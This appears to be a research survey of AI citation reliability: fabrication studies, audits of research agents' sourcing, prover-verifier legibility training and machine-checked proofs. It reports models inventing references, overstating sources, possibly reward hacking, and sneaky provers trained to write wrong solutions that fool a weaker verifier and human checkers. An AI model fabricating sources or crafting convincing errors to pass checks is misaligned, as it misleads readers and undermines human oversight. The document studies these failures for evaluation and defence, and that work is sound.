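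Each model answered every question under four prompts. The first was the bare question, the second asked for at least two academic citations, the third asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and did not mention sources, and the fourth told the model that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. A program looked the citations up in databases, and a language model with web search checked those the program could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations did not exist, and an answer without citations counted as clean. The study did not assess whether real works supported the claims they were cited for.

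Asking for citations had opposite effects on the base models and on those with post-training.

| Models | Fabrication with the bare question | When asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

When models were asked for citations, the fabrication rate rose among post-trained models and fell among base models, and the two changes differ by 47.8 points. Naboulsi predicted this result, and it holds in all three fields. The base models mostly ignored the request and cited nothing, so their low figure does not show that they are careful. After Naboulsi added three more models, the difference was 41.5 points, and the rise among post-trained models hardly changed. One of the added models, the base model Qwen2.5-72B, went from fabricating about 48% to 72% when asked for citations, so the rate does not fall for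 every base model.

The prompt that asked for three paragraphs tests whether a request for citations increases fabrication only because longer answers have more room for false references. Among post-trained models, the request for citations produced 28.4 points more fabrication than the request for length, after a correction. The registered plan accepted every citation that the databases appeared to confirm, but a hand check found that 8 of 20 such citations were fabricated, so Naboulsi had the language model re-examine 6,852 of them. Without the correction, the gap is 12.6 points. Length alone can't explain the result under either method, although on questions with no correct citation, the request for length led to more fabrication than the request for citations (68% against 61%, with base models included).

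Much of the effect comes from models citing more. An answer with three references has more chances to contain a false one than an answer with one reference. In the analysis with fifteen models, adjusting for the number of citations cut the effect's odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no effect.

### The prediction that failed

Fabrication also rose with training. On questions about obscure works, it went from an estimated 4.8% of answers for base models to 56.7% for final releases. The next table gives the rates over all questions and prompts.

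| Model family | Base | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |

Naboulsi had predicted more specifically that the rise would be steepest for the obscure works. A model is unlikely to remember either an obscure work or one that does not exist, so if poor memory were the whole explanation, it should behave similarly in both cases. If training had taught it to fabricate where doing so is rewarded, it should fabricate most where a source plausibly exists but it can't recall it.

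Contrary to the prediction, fabrication rose about as fast for obscure works as for famous ones. This was weak evidence at first, because Naboulsi had planned to test 23 models but ran only 12, which left a 27% chance of missing an effect of the expected size. After seeing the result, Naboulsi noticed the shortfall, set a rule for adding three models from the original plan, and repeated the analysis. The chance of missing the effect was then 17%, or 31% under the stricter threshold that the plan required for multiple tests. Naboulsi still found no effect, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction. This counts against the idea that models learn to fabricate selectively on hard questions, though they could still have learned a general habit of producing references.

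The timing of the rise also fits poorly with the reward-hacking account. The largest increase, of 20 to 31 points, came when the models learned to imitate example answers, a stage that uses no reward. Preference training added another 12 to 16 points, which reward hacking could explain. The examples might also pass on habits that rewards had created in whichever model or person wrote them, but the study can't show this.

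Naboulsi also tested whether a careless judge would prefer post-trained models' answers. A simple scoring model, given only surface features such as the number and format of the citations, scored the final OLMo model's answer above the base model's 86% of the time. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the higher scores were mostly due to citation count. That makes reward hacking plausible, but Naboulsi had trained the scoring model on a mixture of base and post-trained answers from another model family. It may have learned only that post-trained models cite more, so the result doesn't show that the rewards developers use favour longer reference lists.

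### How far to trust the counts

One person, Naboulsi, made all the human judgements behind these figures. In a blind check of 150 citations, about one in five that the automatic process called fabricated were real, and the process missed about one in five that Naboulsi considered fabricated. A second annotator would matter because the rules require judgement. A real paper with a misspelt author counts as real, while a real title with another paper's authors counts as fabricated, and two careful people could disagree about many cases in between.

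The language model that checked the citations also began labeling a larger share of them fabricated partway through. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and about 49% of the rest, although the mix of citations had barely changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. One of two tests suggested that it affected the prompt that allowed uncertainty differently from the other prompts. Errors of this kind make 56.7% a rough figure, but they are much less likely to have produced a gap as large as 47.8 points. They could account for some of the gap, because the process has more chances to label a real citation fabricated when an answer contains more citations.

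### Following instructions as a rival explanation

Post-training teaches models to do what users ask. A model that is asked for two citations, has no search engine and can't remember a suitable paper may invent two references because the user asked for them. This could happen even if training never rewarded answers for looking well sourced. The request for three paragraphs rules out length as the cause but not obedience, and Naboulsi concludes that the study can't separate obedience from reward hacking.

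The results with the prompt that allowed uncertainty fit the rival explanation well. Compared with the bare question, fabrication fell from 29% to 8% for obscure works and from 55% to 14% where no correct citation existed, again with base models included. One sentence prevented much of the fabrication, as one would expect if the models were following instructions. The share of answers with any citation also fell, from 68% to 32%, so the sentence may have suppressed some real references. A model trained to please raters might respond to the sentence in the same way, so the prompts alone can't show which explanation is right.

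Settling it would take an experiment that changes only the reward. Developers could train copies of one model, rewarding some for the number of citations and others for citations that pass a check, and compare how often the copies fabricate citations. DR Tulu's side experiment had roughly this design, with the citation reward switched on in one run and off in the other. But DR Tulu always had search results to cite, and both runs gave the same unchecked reward for including at least one citation, regardless of how many there were. Naboulsi tested models of 8 to 72 billion parameters working from memory, so the rates may be quite different for larger models or models that can look up their sources.

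## Audits of the citations that research agents produce

DR Tulu is one of many deep research agents, which split a question into smaller ones and search repeatedly before writing a cited report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. A report can cite over a hundred pages, far more than most readers will open, so several research groups have built programs that open the pages and compare them with the report.

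A citation in a research agent's report can fail because the link is dead or invented, the page is off topic, the page does not support the claim, or the claim leaves out the source's qualifications. In the audits, failures are much more common where they are harder to notice.

### Working links to pages that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) audited 14 models in May 2026. Each model ran as an agent with web search and instructions to cite its sources in a set format. A program that used no language model then split each report into sentences and paired each link with its sentence. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program also paired it with the earlier sentences in that passage that had no link.

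The program fetched each cited page and recorded whether it opened. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed this last test, called Fact Check, if the page contradicted it, did not mention the point, or left the judge unsure. Fact Check tests whether the page supports the sentence, not whether the sentence is true, so a true sentence with the wrong source fails.

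| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B, an open model | 84% | 69% | 24% |

A reader who tries a few of GPT-5.4's links will find that they open and look relevant, but will learn very little about whether they support its claims. Support did not reliably improve in newer versions. It rose from 52% to 59% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but fell between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and between GPT-5.2 and 5.4.

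The support scores may be somewhat too low because of how the program pairs sentences with links. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, and the page supports only the last sentence, the program records three failures. Many readers would take the link to cover only the last sentence and consider the other three uncited. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes, since every model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests 30 questions per model.

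This audit also leaves out sentences that have no citation. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared every relevant statement with every source the system listed, cited or not. In August 2025, on 303 questions, 12.5% of the relevant statements from GPT-5's deep research mode had no support in any listed source. The figure was 54% for Gemini, 75% for YouChat, 90% for Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper mode and 97.5% for Perplexity. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with the finding that 58% of its citations were accurate, unless most of the accurate ones were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

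An agent can also get facts right without citing sources that the reader can check. *DREAM* (2026) reports near-zero citation scores for two open-source agents, Tongyi Deep Research and Smolagents running Claude Opus 4.6, because they rarely tied a claim to a source. Tongyi still scored 55 for factual accuracy, compared with 45 for a LangChain agent running GPT-5.

### More searching, less support

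Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make before writing. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every setting, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. The paper's headline result is an average fall of about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. It is the mean of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6, so it describes neither model.

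Onweller and colleagues think that agents mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. An agent with two searches may also write a short report of simple claims, while one with 150 makes more ambitious claims that a single page is less likely to support. The paper doesn't report how many citations each data point is based on, so GPT-5.4's sudden drop at 150 calls could also be partly due to chance.

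Whatever the cause, if these figures hold up, longer searches give the reader more citations to check and a smaller share that pass. This matters for matching support to stakes because letting the agent search for longer is the obvious way to put more effort into a serious question.

### Links that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated dead links from invented ones by looking up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link as dead if the archive had a copy of the page and as invented if it didn't, although the archive misses some real pages.

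Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode invented 13.3% of its links, and another 5.2% were dead. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, and another 6.6% were dead. Eight ordinary models with web search invented between 3% and 9%. For four of these, all from OpenAI, every failed link was invented, which suggests the models were writing some addresses themselves instead of copying them from search results.

This kind of error is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests a link and checks the archive, and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate breakdown of the final answers in the same paper gives a slightly higher share of likely invented links, up to 1.8%. The program could not classify another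 10% to 20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it or charged for access, but 89% of the 600 of these links checked in a real browser led to a live page.

urlhealth helps only if the model is capable enough to use its results. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5-nano ran the program and then kept proposing links that it had just flagged. The program also checks only whether a page exists. If a model replaces an invented link with a working link to an unhelpful page, the new link passes the check and the error becomes harder for a reader to notice.

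### Conclusions stronger than their sources

The most recent audit, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026), examines "smoothing", in which claims leave out their sources' qualifications. In one example, a report says that a method of training AI across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence shows that the method reduces the problem, but performance still drops as the data differ more, and privacy attacks remain possible.

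Comparing a sentence with its own citation often misses this, because the cited page may well support the claim while another source in the same report limits it. The researchers therefore extracted each report's main conclusions and searched all the documents the report cited. One model looked for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another looked for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model read both sets of evidence and scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement and 4 or more as a severe one.

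The table gives the results on one of their four sets of questions, with more than 400 conclusions for each system.

| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST, an open agent | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

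DR Tulu's citation reward compared each claim only with the snippets cited for it, so mentioning a source that disagreed did not increase that reward.

One likely cause is that agents cite pages they have not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. They relied on search snippets for the rest. Luna's snippets had a median length of 585 characters, which is too short to include many of a paper's limitations.

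Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full text of the documents they had cited and instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The instructions alone reduced it only to 26% for Luna and 44% for Sonnet 5, and the documents alone to 23% and 51%.

Processing full documents takes a lot of compute, and the resulting reports were 30% to 40% longer. But for a serious question, having the agent read its existing sources in full is a more promising use of extra effort than having it search for new ones.

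### Finding the step that causes the error

Many research agents are really teams of models. Searchers summarise pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems in August 2026. They compared what each model wrote with what it had received, and sorted the errors into four types:

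- The model wrote something its input did not support.
- It used information that had arrived without a citation.
- It used cited information and left out the citation.
- It kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

The best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, had a citation recall of 59%, so about two in five sentences that needed support lacked it. MS-Agent reached 29% and TrajectoryKit 7%. Most of the errors by MS-Agent's orchestrator were in citations, not facts. Some of its citations pointed to the system's internal notes, which are no use to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which runs a small open model at every step, mostly failed by attributing invented statistics to real sources.

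Models made few mistakes when they handled one document at a time. AI-Q's searcher lost important context in 4% of the passages it extracted from single pages, but when it summarised all the results of a search together, 62% of its sentences had an error. This fits Onweller and colleagues' explanation of why extra searching does harm, since each new source is one more to combine.

In AI-Q, the tracing attributed 85% of the errors in the final report to the orchestrator. That figure partly reflects the method, which works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first model that made a mistake. The method therefore misses a researcher's earlier error if the orchestrator made another in the same sentence.

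Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple repairs on 50 questions. Replacing the researchers' notes with the original passages raised citation recall from 65% to 70% and precision from 88% to 94%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information also raised recall to 70%, and it raised precision to 91%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the gains in recall could be due to chance.

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose making it routine to trace claims to their sources. Agents would keep a record that links each claim to the reasoning steps and source passages behind it, and labels each link as supporting or contradicting the claim. They suggest four measures of a report: the share of claims with a complete trail, the share of citations that support their claim, the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions, and the average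 number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

The last of these is close to what a reader cares about, and none of the other audits measures it. But the average weights all claims equally, so an agent could score well by making hundreds of trivial claims easy to check while leaving the dangerous one hard to check. The proposal is also untested beyond a small worked example. If a language model writes the record, it can mislabel a link in it just as it can miscite a page.

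### How far to trust the judges

All of these audits except the link study rely on language models to judge whether sources support the claims that cite them. The researchers compared some of these judgements with human ones.

| Audit | What people checked | Agreement with the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 100 pairs of statement and source | Correlation of 0.62 |
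| Hirsch and colleagues | 50 sentences | Same label for 76% |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | 73 conclusions | Same score for 56%, within one point for 93% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 50 to 100 judgements | Not reported |

Some of the disagreement comes from the task, since Singha Roy and colleagues' two human annotators gave the same score only 58% of the time. The judge agreed with a person about as well as another person did. The absolute rates are still uncertain, because the annotator agreed with the judge on 62% of the conclusions that the judge considered materially overstated. If the same share held for Claude Sonnet 5, its rate of materially overstated conclusions would fall from 60% to about 37%, plus any overstatements that the judge missed.

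Rankings of research agents depend less on the choice of judge model than scores do, as *DRACO* (2026) shows. Perplexity published this benchmark in February, with 100 tasks based on real requests to its research agent. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each task, and a judge model marks which ones a report meets. Perplexity's agent running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. It came first with all three judges, and the next few systems also stayed in the same order.

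Later scores are hard to compare because they depend on which model judges the citations. A Steel.dev leaderboard lists Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4%, a score from Anthropic's own test, which used an Anthropic model as judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 80.4% with the same judge and 58.8% with a Gemini model as judge.

### Whether citations improve where errors cost more

DRACO reports results by field, including law and medicine. The first three columns give scores for the whole report, and the last gives scores for the citation criteria only. All the scores come from Perplexity's paper, which used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

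| System | All fields | Law | Medicine | Citations, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, running Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 90.2% | 80.5% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 59.8% | 88.6% | 72.5% | 56.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 83.5% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 45.8% |

Every system did better in law than overall, and all but Gemini also did better in medicine. That doesn't show that their citations were better in those fields, because the paper doesn't split the citation scores by field. Each field also has its own tasks and criteria, and those for law may be easier to meet. Perplexity's first place on its own benchmark deserves some caution, although its experts revised tasks on which its agent scored above 90%.

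*DRACO* weights errors by the harm they could do. A dangerous medical recommendation can lower a report's score by up to 500 points, whereas penalties outside medicine are typically 10 to 25 points and meeting a criterion earns at most 20. But medical tasks have the fewest criteria about citations, 3.0 on average compared with 4.8 across all fields, and legal tasks have 3.3. A system can therefore score well in medicine and law by getting the facts right, even if a doctor or lawyer would struggle to check them.

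The link study has more direct evidence, from 168,021 links in answers to questions in 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead or invented, compared with 9.4% across all fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was also higher in medicine (5.3%, compared with 4.2% overall). GPT-5.1's rate was lower in medicine (7.1%, compared with 8.5% overall), although Rao and colleagues describe the field as a problem for all three models. *Verified Misguidance* had similarly found that most models cite unsuitable sources more often on questions about health and money.

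General research agents therefore do not consistently cite more carefully where an error would do more harm. But comparing fields is a weak test, because medical pages may just be harder to find or more likely to move. None of these audits ran a better test, which would ask an agent for the same fact twice, once for a quiz and once for a prescription, and compare the citations.

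## Prover-verifier games: training derivations that a weaker checker can follow

A model can't quote a document that states how much paint a particular flat needs or when a particular loan will be paid off, so it has to support its answer with a derivation. How the model writes the derivation affects its legibility, which is how easily a checker can tell whether the solution is correct.

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its working illegible. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school arithmetic problems. The model became much more accurate but began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, its working was largely unintelligible, although its answers were still correct. OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier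 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from heavily trained models as when judging those from less heavily trained ones.

Newer models have a similar problem. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) gave weaker models unfinished reasoning from 12 stronger models and measured how much it helped them complete the task. Reasoning from the most accurate models, and from the most concise ones, helped least.

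### The players and their rewards

Kirchner and colleagues tried to preserve legibility with a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, trained with about a thousandth of the computation, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a human reader who is less capable than the prover.

For each problem, a prompt assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. In both roles, the prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions train the verifier to find well-hidden mistakes. Otherwise, a prover could raise its score by exploiting the verifier's weaknesses instead of writing more clearly.

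The game is designed to produce two properties. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* gives the right final answer to problem *x*, and 0 otherwise. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the verifier accepts the solution, and 0 otherwise.

- **Completeness:** *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 for every problem *x*, where *h* is the helpful prover. The helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions.
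- **Soundness:** if *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0, for every problem *x* and every prover *s* of the same type as *h*. The verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a stable outcome, where neither side can do better, exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach that outcome. In practice, they looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool.

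Training alternates between the two models. In each round, a fresh verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds. A fresh copy of the prover then trains against that verifier. Solutions that fooled the verifier in one round become training examples for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find a new way to fool it.

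### One round on a school problem

In one of OpenAI's examples, the task is to find the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 3 × 3 × 5 = 45.

Suppose the verifier has finished training for the round and the prover writes four solutions. The training program subtracts the solutions' average score from each score, so a positive score means a solution is more convincing than average. The scores in this table are illustrative, and the last two columns show what the same solutions would earn in each role.

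| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, with clear steps | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 36, with one slip in a tidy solution | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 45, with muddled steps | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 20, with obvious nonsense | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Any solution that scores below average earns −1, so in the helpful role a correct but muddled solution earns no more than nonsense. This pushes the prover to write clearly. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of looking for mistakes.

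OpenAI published two of the sneaky prover's answers to this problem. The one from round 1 correctly works out that Shawna is 9, but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. The one from round 3 makes Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal the mistake, which is that the first multiplication should be 3 × 3 because Shawna is three times as old as Aliya. Some late attempts were much cruder. Another high-scoring solution from round 3 gives November 11 days and counts 14 days from 1 November to 28 February.

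To test whether the verifiers had become harder to fool, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them. The attackers generally needed more training to beat verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. But a verifier as large as the prover did not improve from round to round, and the prover trained with it wrote solutions that were accurate but hard to read. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation was too weak. The prover trained against it padded its answer about Shawna's father with sentences about "useful naming conventions" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. The researchers didn't tune the settings for each size, which may explain some of these failures.

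### What people could check in 45 seconds

The researchers then tested whether people could also follow solutions that were legible to a small model. They asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model, from two stages of the model trained only for correctness, and from the helpful prover after each round. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and received no feedback. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

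People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The game therefore kept solutions about as legible as they were at the start while the prover became more accurate, but there is no evidence that it made them clearer.

The incorrect solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten judges and a one-minute limit, in which the judges' accuracy fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the fall, although practice should have improved their accuracy. If the result holds up, tricks that fool a small model also fool people. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model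 under different prompts, so the same training taught it both to explain clearly and to mislead.

### What legibility cost

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to be easy to check. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover in this experiment gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone.

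A loss of accuracy this large can cancel out the benefit to the reader. Suppose readers wrongly accept 15% of incorrect solutions when the working is legible and 30% when it is not. OpenAI found roughly this ratio, although its figure also counts correct solutions that people wrongly rejected.

| Model | Wrong answers per 100 | Share that readers miss | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for correctness | 20 | 30% | 6 |
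| Helpful prover | 40 | 15% | 6 |
| Legible model with no tax | 20 | 15% | 3 |

On these figures, the helpful prover leaves the reader with as many undetected errors as the illegible model, and with 20 fewer correct answers. If nobody checks the solutions, it leaves twice as many errors as the illegible model. Training a model this way for every question would be a poor way to match the support for a claim to the cost of an error, since most answers are not worth checking.

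### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could write it up. Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They trained a solver for correctness alone and then kept it fixed. A translator reads the solver's working and rewrites it as a clear solution with the same final answer. A sneaky translator also receives the correct answer and writes a convincing solution that ends in a different answer. A small verifier scores both kinds of solution, and training alternates in rounds as before.

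Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. In the original version, a prover that makes any mistakes can't be complete. In theirs, the verifier only has to accept the translator's correct solutions, so a model can be fully checkable without always being right.

The solver and translator were both Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and the verifier was Qwen2 (1.5 billion), all small, old models. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school arithmetic problems.

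| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Reproduction of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the gap of nearly 35 points between the solver and the reproduction probably overstates the accuracy lost in the original game, which was about 20 points. Kim and Lee used different models, prompts and training methods, and they stopped the reproduction at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They also note that their reproduced prover did no rough working before writing its solution, while the translator could start from the solver's. This may account for some of the difference.

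Kim and Lee did not test whether people could follow the translations. They observe that the solutions became shorter and better structured, but one of their examples gives reason to doubt that people could follow them. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver must find the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's version gives 126 books for today and then "Answer: 168", without the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps and ends with 126. A reader who checks only whether the answer follows from the steps would accept the wrong solution and question the right one. To tell these two solutions apart, the verifier would have to work out some of the answer itself.

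A faithful translator also passes on the solver's mistakes. Here the solver was wrong 43% of the time, so about the same share of the tidy translations ended in a wrong answer.

The reward penalizes making wrong answers convincing, but only weakly. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation with an above-average score of *v* gets a reward of −*v*, and one with a below-average score gets −2. The program compares four translations at a time and rescales their scores to have a standard deviation of 1, so *v* never exceeds about 1.7. A translation that makes a wrong answer look convincing therefore always loses less than one that makes it look doubtful. The translator also isn't told whether the solver was right, so it could avoid making a wrong answer convincing only if it found the mistake itself.

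### Keeping translation for serious questions

Because the translator is a separate model, a service could run it only when an error would do serious harm. Someone settling a bet would get only the solver's answer, while someone working out loan repayments would also get a readable derivation. The service could also save the solver's working and translate it only on request, which would let readers decide, since they often know the stakes better than the model does. With the original game, an operator would have to run two provers or accept lower accuracy on every question. Kim and Lee translated every answer, so they did not test using the translator selectively.

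Translation helps only if the reader then checks the solution. A tidy derivation may look more trustworthy than the solver's tangled one, so someone who only skims it could be worse off. One safeguard would be to keep the verifier running and have the system abstain when the stakes are high and the verifier's score is low. *Trust but Verify* (2026) studies a related method in which one model questions another, and the outcome decides which answers to accept. It warns that a model may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones on subjects near the limit of its competence. This safeguard is therefore least reliable on the hardest questions.

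Readers can also do more checking when more is at stake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions an argument piece by piece. The person accepts the claim only after it has passed enough checks to bring the risk of accepting a false claim below a level they chose in advance.

Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, even allowing for the reader's mistakes. The risk of accepting it is then at most about 3% after five checks and 0.1% after ten. But a true claim can also fail a check, because the model explains a step badly or the reader slips. If a true claim passes each check 98% of the time, it has a 90% chance of passing all five checks and an 82% chance of passing all ten. Extra checks are worthwhile when accepting a false claim would do much more harm than rejecting a true one.

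Checks this informative can take a lot of work. If one step in an eight-step solution is wrong, a reader has to check four randomly chosen steps to have an even chance of finding it. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a model in place of the person, and the answers that passed without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Proofs that a machine can check

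A formal proof comes closest to perfect soundness. The prover writes the claim and every step of the argument in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that nonsense written by a language model does no harm in such a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

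In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem published proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

Fuzz tests check whether a library crashes when fed many varied inputs. They can try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them up to a given size. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal claims. Claude then proved that the programs would not crash on any input up to 64 MB. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

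The proofs run to about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody could check that many lines by reading them, so the proof checker checks them instead.

Mathematics has even more lopsided examples. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one sentence to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, which has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines, and no human has read it.

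### Reading what was proved

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal claim, but someone still has to confirm that the formal claim means what its author says it means. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. This error is much like an unsupported citation, since the proof is genuine but does not back the paper's claim.

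This reading can take anything from a minute to days. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, describes using Claude to formalise arguments from a research paper. Most of the human work went into the definitions and claims, which people reviewed dozens of times. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to inspect a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand, and setting the formal claims beside plain English versions helped further.

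Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar division of work for the cryptographic library used in Windows. AI agents write the proofs, and people review the formal versions of the published standards and the main properties to prove.

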